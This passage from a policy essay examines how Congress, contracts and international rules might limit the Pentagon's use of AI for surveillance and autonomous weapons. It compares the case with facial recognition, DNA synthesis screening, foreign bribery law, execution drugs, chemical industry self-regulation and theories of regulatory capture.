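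The House committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change", but the Pentagon would write the new text. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

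In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the act. A new text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8 with a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. As of early December, Congress had not passed it, so none of the proposed limits was law. The summer drafts show what legislators were willing to propose, but the final act may be weaker.

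### Contracts that rely on existing law

OpenAI tried to get similar protection by tying its contract's limits to the laws and Pentagon policies in force when it signed, so a later weakening of Directive 3000.09 should not loosen them. OpenAI also has grounds to end the deal if the Pentagon breaks those limits, an option that citizens who object to the same conduct don't have.

An amendment to the House defense bill used the same technique. It would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that violates its privacy directive "as in effect on the date of the enactment" (House Rules Committee, 2026). Unlike OpenAI's contract, a statute written this way protects every seller and doesn't lapse when a contract expires.

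Even with the date fixed, the government can still interpret the law broadly. From 2006 to 2015, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that practically all call records were relevant. The public learned of the program in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized it. A company that had sold the NSA software for "any lawful use" in 2006 could have spent nine years supporting the program while government lawyers assured the company that it was legal.

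Congress could have written the phone records law more tightly, and eventually it did. A seller can't set a tighter limit than the law by referring to the law in its contract. It has to write its own definition into the contract, as Anthropic wanted to do.

### Limits that can be met in name only

In a statement carried by Newswav, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in "mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's two limits seem to forbid the same uses. The two sides still fought bitterly, partly because these terms can mean very different things.

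Amodei's main example of mass surveillance is the purchase of commercial data, which is often legal. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought. The House amendment's other test is whether the surveillance would require a warrant if a police officer did it. An agency that reads the 2018 ruling this way could conclude that no warrant would be required and keep buying the data.

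The word "mass" is also a problem, because an agency could assemble records on everyone in the country, search them for one named person at a time, and describe each search as targeted. Slotkin's requirement of a legal basis for each person would be a much weaker test if it applied only to those searches and not to building the database.

Legislators must also decide whom to protect. Slotkin's bill refers to people in the United States, a group that includes foreign visitors but not Americans abroad. While Schiff was drafting his bill, he told an interviewer that he had not settled how it would treat non-citizens or define autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to a copy of the interview on techyes.

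With weapons, the difficulty is deciding how much a human must do. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers using a system called Lavender often spent about 20 seconds on each target it suggested before authorizing a bombing. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would not have applied, because a human approved every strike.

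A bipartisan bill from July would make every intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" weakens this limit, because a person who watches a screen without approving anything might be enough. The bill's other main rule is much harder to meet in name only. For five years, commanders would have to confirm each AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI. An investigator can check afterwards whether a commander did that far more easily than whether the level of human judgment was appropriate.

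A rule about human judgment also does not address Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which is that current models are too unreliable. An attentive operator can still approve a bad target if the system gives a convincing reason for it. Testing would help more, but congress.wiki's summary of Slotkin's bill warns that a poorly defined human baseline for comparison could let risky systems through.

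### Enforcing a rule against the Pentagon

A government agency can fine a company that breaks the law, but when the Pentagon breaks it, another part of the government has to notice and be willing to act. Congress can cut off the money, but this does not always work. In 2014 the Obama administration freed five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for an American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent money it had no authority to spend, but nobody faced charges.

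People under surveillance have trouble suing because they can rarely prove they were watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts could not sue because the threat was too speculative.

This makes Schiff's records and whistleblower protections more useful than they may look. A software engineer with a security clearance might be the only person outside the chain of command who sees a violation. The draft Senate bill's incident register could also help, but the Pentagon would decide which of its own failures to record. Congress could instead give an inspector general access to the contracts and usage logs, as a check that does not depend on the buyer's candor.

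Sellers are badly placed to enforce these limits themselves. Anthropic could not see what military users typed, and a company that reported its largest customer would risk losing future contracts. Sellers still benefit when others enforce the limits, because in the two-company example each company gains 0.6 for every percentage-point drop in the chance of cheating.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

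The Trump administration argues mainly from democracy. Voters elect the President and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, but they did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If every supplier could set limits on the use of its products, the military would have to plan around the opinions of several companies, and those opinions can change with a new chief executive or new investors. Someone who likes Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to help defend a particular ally.

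This is a strong argument against letting companies make military policy permanently, but it also supports having Congress make that policy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to write rules for the armed forces. Officials who object to a company's limits because no one elected its executives can't make the same objection to a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

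Slotkin made this point to Pentagon nominees at a hearing, telling them, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law." She blamed Congress, "on a bipartisan basis". *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) places the defense bill in a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Those disagreements may help explain why some Republicans supported limits on a department run by their own party.

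Because Congress has not passed a ban, the Pentagon may do whatever existing law allows, but that doesn't mean a company must sell to it. The Pentagon could have respected both its own authority and Anthropic's right to choose its customers by buying a model without Anthropic's limits from another company. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, took a similar view in March, when he said it was reasonable for a contractor to hold that there are things the military shouldn't do.

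Companies that use the democratic argument also have to accept its consequences. If Congress debates autonomous weapons and allows them under human supervision, a developer that refuses to supply them can no longer say that the law hasn't caught up. It could still refuse on grounds of conscience or reliability, but with less public support. A weak statute could therefore leave a cautious company worse off than no statute, because customers and competitors could cite it as proof that the matter is settled.

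### Rules for other countries' armies

International rules could help companies that an American statute would not, such as a French company whose own army asks for autonomous weapons or an American company that wants to refuse a foreign army. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without settling whether any rules should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

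The talks take place under a 1980 convention on particularly harmful weapons. A 1995 protocol to that convention forbids countries to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone else. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons would limit both buyers and sellers. A French developer could then tell its own army that France had given up such weapons, and tell a foreign customer that France did not allow their export.

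But a protocol binds only the countries that join it, and those countries need their own laws to control what companies sell. If France joined and Russia did not, the French army would give up a weapon that Russia could still build, so countries face the same collective action problem as AI companies. Governments might accept that disadvantage for a weapon they consider unreliable or of little use, as many did with blinding lasers, but they are less likely to accept it for one they expect to decide battles.

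A nonbinding text would still give companies a common definition of the weapons to avoid, written by governments instead of competitors. Each company could adopt the definition separately, without an agreement that antitrust law might forbid. But the text would not stop a competitor from accepting a contract that another company refused. The talks concern only weapons, so they would not affect domestic surveillance.

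## Earlier cases: facial recognition, DNA synthesis, bribery, execution drugs and chemicals

Companies in other industries faced this choice before frontier AI developers. Some turned away business they thought harmful and asked for a law that would make competitors do the same. American exporters became subject to such a law without asking for it, and chemical companies wrote their own code of conduct.

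| Case | What companies gave up | What they asked for | Rule that came | Who carried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Sales to police | A national law | State and city laws, none federal | Other software vendors | Police kept using it |
| DNA synthesis | Suspicious orders, and some speed and profit on the rest | Mandatory screening for all suppliers | A condition on US research money | Suppliers that skip screening | Gaps remain among US suppliers |
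| Foreign bribery | Contracts that required a bribe | First a weaker law, then the same law abroad | A US ban in 1977, a treaty in 1997 | Foreign competitors | Studies disagree about lost business |
| Execution drugs | Sales to prisons | Usually nothing | British and EU export controls | Pharmacies that mix drugs to order | Executions slowed, then recovered |
| Chemicals | Money for safety and cleaner plants | Nothing | Only the industry's own code | Members that ignored the code | Members improved no faster than non-members |

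### Facial recognition

In July 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the US government to regulate facial recognition. He wrote in *Facial recognition technology* that it was more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. The Trump administration used much the same argument against Anthropic eight years later. Smith used it to argue for a law, because Microsoft didn't want to decide what police could do.

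Smith said in 2019 that Microsoft had turned down a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft refused because its facial recognition software had learned mostly from pictures of white men, so officers would have wrongly held women and minorities more often. It also declined to put the software on cameras across the capital of a country that the watchdog Freedom House rated as not free.

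The law that Microsoft proposed in December 2018 covered more than police surveillance. Vendors would have to explain what their software could not do and let outsiders test it for bias. A qualified person would have to review a match before anyone used it for a decision that could seriously harm someone. While it waited for a law, Microsoft also adopted six principles, including a promise not to deploy the software where it thought surveillance would endanger democratic freedoms.

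Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a facial recognition law in March 2020 with the company's support. Since July 2021 the state's police have needed a warrant to track someone by face or identify people in real time, except in emergencies and a few other cases such as searches for missing people. They still don't need a warrant for the most common use, comparing a suspect's photograph with a database. Agencies must publish a report on any system they plan to use, and vendors must open their software to independent tests. The American Civil Liberties Union's Washington branch had wanted a moratorium instead.

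Two months after the law passed, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. Within four days in June, three companies made pledges:

- IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software.
- Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition face-matching software for one year, and hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules.
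- Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights.

Amazon and Microsoft tied their refusals to a law, but this gave Congress little reason to act because none of the three companies was a leading supplier to police. Microsoft said it had no such customers at the time, and Amazon's best-known one was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Smith himself warned that the country would be no better off if every responsible company left the market to those unwilling to take a stand.

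Other vendors kept selling. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after using a DataWorks Plus facial recognition system that ran on algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with Clearview worth several million dollars.

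Congress considered bills to restrict the technology in 2020, 2021 and 2023 and passed none of them, so Microsoft's condition remains unmet. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon answered that its ban had only ever covered police use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and was still in force. In 2023 IBM took a contract to build a biometric matching platform that police would use for the British Home Office. It said the work was consistent with its 2020 pledge because it did not involve mass surveillance. In 2024 Microsoft added a ban on facial recognition for US police to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service. All three companies can claim to have kept their promises, which suggests that the promises were narrow.

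Rules for police did more, although they had gaps too. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times. Virginia all but banned local police from using the technology in 2021, then loosened the law a year later. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. That rule applies whichever vendor Detroit uses, and Williams, who had been wrongly arrested, could enforce it in court.

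### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom stretches of DNA online. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few could help someone build a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences. If an order matches, they investigate the customer before deciding whether to fill it. The consortium represents most of the world's synthesis capacity, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

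Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA supplier that screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a supplier who skips it may win the order. He therefore wants Congress to make screening mandatory, with audits and penalties.

A careful DNA supplier loses little money by refusing dangerous orders, because they are rare. Most of the cost comes from checking its other customers, some of whom may leave because they want their DNA sooner or cheaper. AI companies have a similar problem with cyberattacks, because filters that stop attackers also hinder legitimate security researchers. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was different, because the disputed customer was itself the source of the revenue.

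Screening was voluntary, and in tests several US companies shipped pieces of viruses on the government's list of especially dangerous agents without checking who was buying, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Someone who means harm needs only one careless supplier, so the consortium's large market share offers less protection than it seems to.

The US government first used its research budget to close the gap. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal grants would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after his deadline.

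The new policy is much stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier that wants to sell to federally funded scientists must use screening software verified by a government laboratory, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government will test suppliers itself, whereas under the 2024 framework suppliers vouched for themselves. A scientist who buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

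Although these duties are tied to the buyer's funding, they change how suppliers compete. A company that skips screening saves a little on each order but loses its university customers, so most suppliers must screen to sell to a large market. A supplier that sells only to private customers still has no duty to screen. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to use a federal grant, so the uncovered sales, even if they are a small share of the market, may include the orders that most need screening. The NTI article adds that a later administration could revise the policy, and that the government laboratory's work depends on funding.

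Several bills would cover every supplier. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced one directing the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists audits and civil penalties of up to $750,000 for organizations.

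In June, scientists, security experts and the heads of major AI companies called for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis in an open letter, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would not bear the cost of screening, which would guard against one of the worst things a customer could do with their models. The bill's supporters hope for a vote early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

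The DNA synthesis industry largely wants regulation and has support from both parties, but after years of asking it still has no law. A bill on DNA screening was already part of a Senate health package in 2023, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Nobody in this case is defending the dangerous customer, and that customer is not the government, so AI companies asking for limits on the military should expect to wait longer.

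Foreign suppliers are a smaller worry in DNA synthesis than in some other industries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that they may adopt American rules to keep selling in the United States, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. But the risks Hopkins lists include regulatory capture, congressional gridlock and rules that fail to keep up with the technology.

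### Foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Lockheed, for example, had paid people in Japan, Italy and the Netherlands to help sell its aircraft. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. These companies had to give up contracts they could win only with a bribe.

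American law banned companies from bribing foreign officials, but their foreign competitors faced no such ban. German companies could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until the late 1990s. The American law therefore had high leakage in the two-company model. As the model predicts, large American business groups spent most of the 1980s lobbying to repeal or weaken it.

The law's cost to American companies is hard to establish. *Forbidden Payment*, a 1995 study by the economist James Hines, examined four measures of American business in countries where bribery was common, all of which fell sharply after 1977. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without making bribery much less important in international business.

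Other researchers found less harm. John Graham (1984) compared American export performance in countries where companies said the law hurt them with performance elsewhere, and found no sign of damage in the law's first few years. Shang-Jin Wei (2000) found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but no more than investors from other rich countries did. In a 1981 survey by Congress's auditors, more than 30% of companies doing business abroad said the law had cost them sales, though companies that wanted a weaker law had a reason to report losses.

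Weak enforcement may explain part of the disagreement. For two decades the government brought only a few cases a year, so some companies may have kept paying bribes, while others may have lost business by obeying a law that their American competitors ignored. Country averages can hide both effects. They also can't separate the effect of the law from other events in corrupt countries after 1977, such as the debt crises of the early 1980s. There is enough evidence to say that some companies lost contracts, but it is too mixed to show how much business the United States lost overall.

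American companies could not get the law repealed, so they tried to get it extended. In 1988 Congress told the executive branch to seek similar laws from trading partners through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to Politicsweb's *How the US outlaws bribery in foreign lands*, the United States and 33 other countries signed the resulting convention in 1997. The next year Congress extended the American law to foreigners who commit part of a bribery scheme on US territory. Foreign companies with shares listed in New York already had to obey it.

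The ban seems to have worked better once more countries adopted it. Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra (2008) found that investors from countries that adopted the convention put less money into corrupt countries. American investors did too, but only once the convention was in place, which conflicts with Hines's account of a sharp early fall. Reviewing enforcement also helped. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) surveyed foreign investors in Vietnam, using a method that hid each company's answer so that managers could be honest. Companies from member countries became less likely to pay bribes after the OECD began reviewing how well those countries enforced their laws.

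Many countries still enforced the ban weakly. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International classed only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers among 47 leading exporting countries. On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery investigations for 180 days, arguing that excessive enforcement harmed American competitiveness. The exporters had made the same complaint in the 1980s, when many more countries allowed foreign bribes.

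Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, let investigations resume in June 2025 under new guidelines. Prosecutors were to consider whether a bribe had deprived American companies of a fair chance to compete, and to prioritize cases involving drug cartels and national security. The department also dropped some existing cases.

The statute never changed. A company that paid a bribe during the pause could still face charges from a later administration, since the usual time limit is five years. Britain, France and Switzerland had also announced a joint anti-corruption task force that March, so a cautious company still had a legal reason to refuse. But the companies most tempted to pay would have noticed that one President could greatly weaken the law in a day.

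### Execution drugs

Until 2011 most American states that used lethal injection began executions with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Hospira, the only US maker, had planned to produce it at a plant in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that no prison would use it in executions. Hospira could not give one and stopped making the drug.

During a shortage, some prisons had already turned to British suppliers, including a tiny wholesaler in the back of a London driving school. Britain restricted exports of thiopental to the United States in November 2010. In a letter published by the UK Parliament as *Export of Drugs to the United States*, the government then announced controls on three more drugs and asked the European Commission to apply them across the EU.

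Prisons next switched to pentobarbital, another sedative. Its Danish maker, Lundbeck, tried to block sales to any US prison, the Death Penalty Information Center reported. In December 2011 the Commission brought eight such drugs under tight export control. Exporters had to provide assurances that nobody would use them for executions, according to CHEManager's *EU Puts Squeeze On Drug Supplies For U.S. Executions* (2011).

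Carreau (2012) reported in *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* that the rule stopped short of a ban because hospitals need these drugs. Reprieve, a British group that campaigns against the death penalty, wanted a broader rule covering any drug a prison might use.

The makers did not need a law to persuade them because, in the two-company model's terms, the profit from the sale and the competitive penalty were both tiny. A few executions a year brought in almost nothing, and a competitor that supplied a prison gained no advantage with hospitals. The makers' dislike of executions and fear of appearing in a news story about one easily outweighed both. Dozens of companies eventually adopted such restrictions, each for its own reasons, so they had little need for an agreement that antitrust law might forbid.

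The law was more useful against sellers who did not mind supplying drugs for executions. A small wholesaler with no reputation to protect had little reason to refuse a prison's order, and an export control could stop the sale when the makers' disapproval could not. The decision was also easy for European governments, because they already opposed the death penalty and gave up very little by restricting sales to prisons in another country.

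These measures created a shortage that slowed executions, and states then looked for drugs elsewhere. Texas and others bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need federal approval for each product. Florida and others used midazolam, a common sedative that many companies made. Many states also passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, which protected the sellers from the embarrassment that had pushed the larger companies to act.

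Drug companies also had trouble enforcing their terms. In 2017 the drug distributor McKesson sued Arkansas, alleging that the state's prison department had used a doctor's medical license to buy a muscle relaxant that McKesson had agreed not to supply for executions. Arkansas kept the drug and carried out four executions that April. Anthropic's usage policy for the military relied on the same kind of contractual promise.

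Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016. The drug shortage was one cause, but courts were also blocking some executions and juries were passing fewer death sentences. States also moved to methods that need no drugs. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. The United States executed more than 40 people in 2025, the most in over a decade. The companies kept most of their own products from being used, but executions continued, and some prisoners probably died more painfully because states used less suitable drugs.

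### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those with good safety records. The US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join. Members agreed to spend money on safety and pollution control, even though a careless competitor could save that money. The program did not involve turning away customers.

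*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code of more than 100 management practices with almost no means of enforcement. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and reported the grade to the industry association, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for breaking the code, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason enforcement was so weak.

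Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the code worked. They took the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each company by how far its plants were above or below that level. They compared how fast members and non-members improved between 1990 and 1996.

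Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and in some of the tests they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that a company that did little could hide behind its membership in the code, because outsiders could not easily tell it from one that had made real changes.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members might also have appeared to pollute more because they reported emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members' cuts sped up after 1990. The code may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

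A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), supports the bleaker reading. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the kind of company that chose to join. Plants whose owners took part polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants whose owners did not, a gap equal to about four years of average improvement across all the plants.

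The association later added outside auditors and a procedure for disciplining members. King credits the research with helping to bring about these changes, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he reports signs that they worked. Later evidence has been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in data from 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

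A likely explanation is that the code specified management practices but did not limit how much a plant could emit. An auditor could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing waste, even if the plan achieved little. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit may likewise approve a safety process that does not make a company's models safe, if they check only whether the company followed it.

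The American nuclear industry also inspects itself, with better means of enforcement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up an institute to inspect their plants. King and Lenox note that the institute has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut. The inspectors know the business, and a public body imposes the penalty, which avoids the antitrust problem of competitors punishing each other. Power companies also had less reason to cheat than most companies, since each usually had its own territory and could not take customers from another by cutting corners.

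### Why some refusals had more effect

The effect of these refusals depended mostly on how many other suppliers the buyers had, and little on the companies' conviction. The drug makers and the facial recognition companies both refused small amounts of business for moral reasons, but only the drug makers caused a shortage. Few companies had government approval to make the drugs, whereas police could choose among several facial recognition vendors that already had most of the market. Frontier AI developers are somewhere in between. Few companies can build the best models, but the Pentagon still found others willing to supply it.

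A shortage also lasts only until the customer finds a substitute. Prisons needed several years to switch because they had to find new suppliers, rewrite their procedures and defend them in court. A buyer of AI can often change models much faster, as the Pentagon did with most of its work on Claude. A refusal by an AI company therefore delays the customer for less time, and legislators would have to act sooner to make use of the delay.

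Someone other than the sellers must also be able to check compliance and punish violations. The OECD's reviews of bribery laws and the nuclear regulator's power to close plants both seem to have changed behavior, while the chemical companies' self-reporting did not. But an outside enforcer can lose interest, as the 2025 bribery order shows, so a rule is safer if more than one body can enforce it. Foreign prosecutors can still bring bribery cases, and private citizens can sue, as Williams did in Detroit over facial recognition.

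Rules also spread further when sellers needed access to a particular market. Foreign companies obeyed the American bribery law partly because they wanted American investors, and DNA suppliers will screen because they want to sell to universities with federal grants. The US government has the same power over AI companies because it is one of their largest potential customers, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" order used that power to penalize careful companies instead of rewarding them.

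## Safety measure or barrier to competitors

An AI company that asks for a law against dangerous sales may also be seeking protection from competitors. Economists have warned about such requests for decades, and they have often been right. American cigarette makers gained from the ban on their television advertising. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suspected a similar motive when AI companies asked for regulation and an antitrust waiver at the same time.

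### How companies profit from regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, rather than to protect the public. He expected powerful industries to seek control over who may enter the business instead of cash subsidies, which would attract new companies that wanted a share. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had also fallen steadily while their freight grew immensely, even though truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

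Stigler also studied state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were tighter where railroads mostly hauled freight over short distances, which is where trucks threatened them most. But limits were looser where the roads were better and heavy trucks did less damage. Stigler's data therefore suggest that both the railroads' interests and the public's interests shaped these rules.

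An essay in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that Stigler's article on economic regulation is worth reading but that he overclaims in his famous line that industries acquire regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate him with the idea.

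Bruce Yandle, an economist who later became executive director of the FTC, reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some companies feared that he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also makes the bootleggers richer.

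Bootleggers profit because the law closes the bars without stopping people from drinking. In the two-company model's terms, their profits come from leakage. If a law stopped American developers from supplying surveillance agencies, the bootleggers would be the sellers it didn't cover, such as foreign developers.

Bar owners might like Sunday closing for a different reason. If every bar closes, each owner saves a day's wages and loses few customers to other bars. A developer that wants everyone to refuse a contract is in much the same position. Critics usually accuse AI companies of wanting rules that bind everyone but are much easier for large companies to follow, which neither example quite matches.

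Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a large company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose it supplies half of a market and many small companies supply the rest. A new product standard adds $2 to the large company's cost per unit and $10 to the small companies'. The small companies cut back and the price goes up. How far it goes up depends on three things:

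- k, the large company's share of the market
- d, the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%
- s, the percentage by which small companies expand when the price rises by 1%

If the large company keeps its output the same, the price rises by c × s(1 − k) / (s(1 − k) + d), where c is the increase in the small companies' costs per unit. With d and s both at 1, the price rises by about $3.33. The large company's own costs rise by $2 per unit, so it gains about $1.33 per unit. If it had 90% of the market, the price would rise by only about $0.91 and the standard would lose it money. It would also lose money if the standard cost every company $10 per unit, because the price always rises by less than the increase in costs.

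A rule is therefore most useful to a large company when small competitors have a substantial share of the market and find the rule more expensive to follow. Testing an AI model costs about the same whether the developer has ten customers or ten million, so a small company pays more per customer and may leave the market or never enter it.

### The carmakers who cooperated on pollution

Companies in an industry can also cooperate to do less for the public while claiming to serve it. In the 1950s and 1960s, car exhaust was a major cause of smog in Los Angeles, and the US government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce it. In 1955 the carmakers agreed to share patents on such devices.

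In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution-control devices. Time reported that the suit accused the industry of "hindering and delaying" the devices since as early as 1953. Such an agreement would have made commercial sense because the devices added to the cost of a car and did nothing for the driver, and once one company installed them, regulators could demand them from all.

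Carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside companies, which made controls mandatory starting with the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own in time.

No court decided whether the companies had conspired. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The companies then settled without admitting liability. Los Angeles County, New York State and others tried to join the case to seek triple damages, but the judge refused.

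The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms. It let the carmakers make joint statements to regulators but still barred them from agreeing to delay a device or to stop a member from filing its own statement.

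The last restriction would also make sense for AI companies. If they agreed on a common safety standard, the most careful company might promise not to exceed it, or not to tell the government that it thought the standard was too weak. An antitrust exemption could forbid such promises. A legal minimum avoids the problem because it leaves each company free to do more.

### What critics say about AI companies

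In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source models.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that only it can easily comply with (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He compared an AI regulator to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted long waits for approval that China would not impose on its own companies.

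The investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting a world where only it and the US government decided who could use powerful AI. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense".

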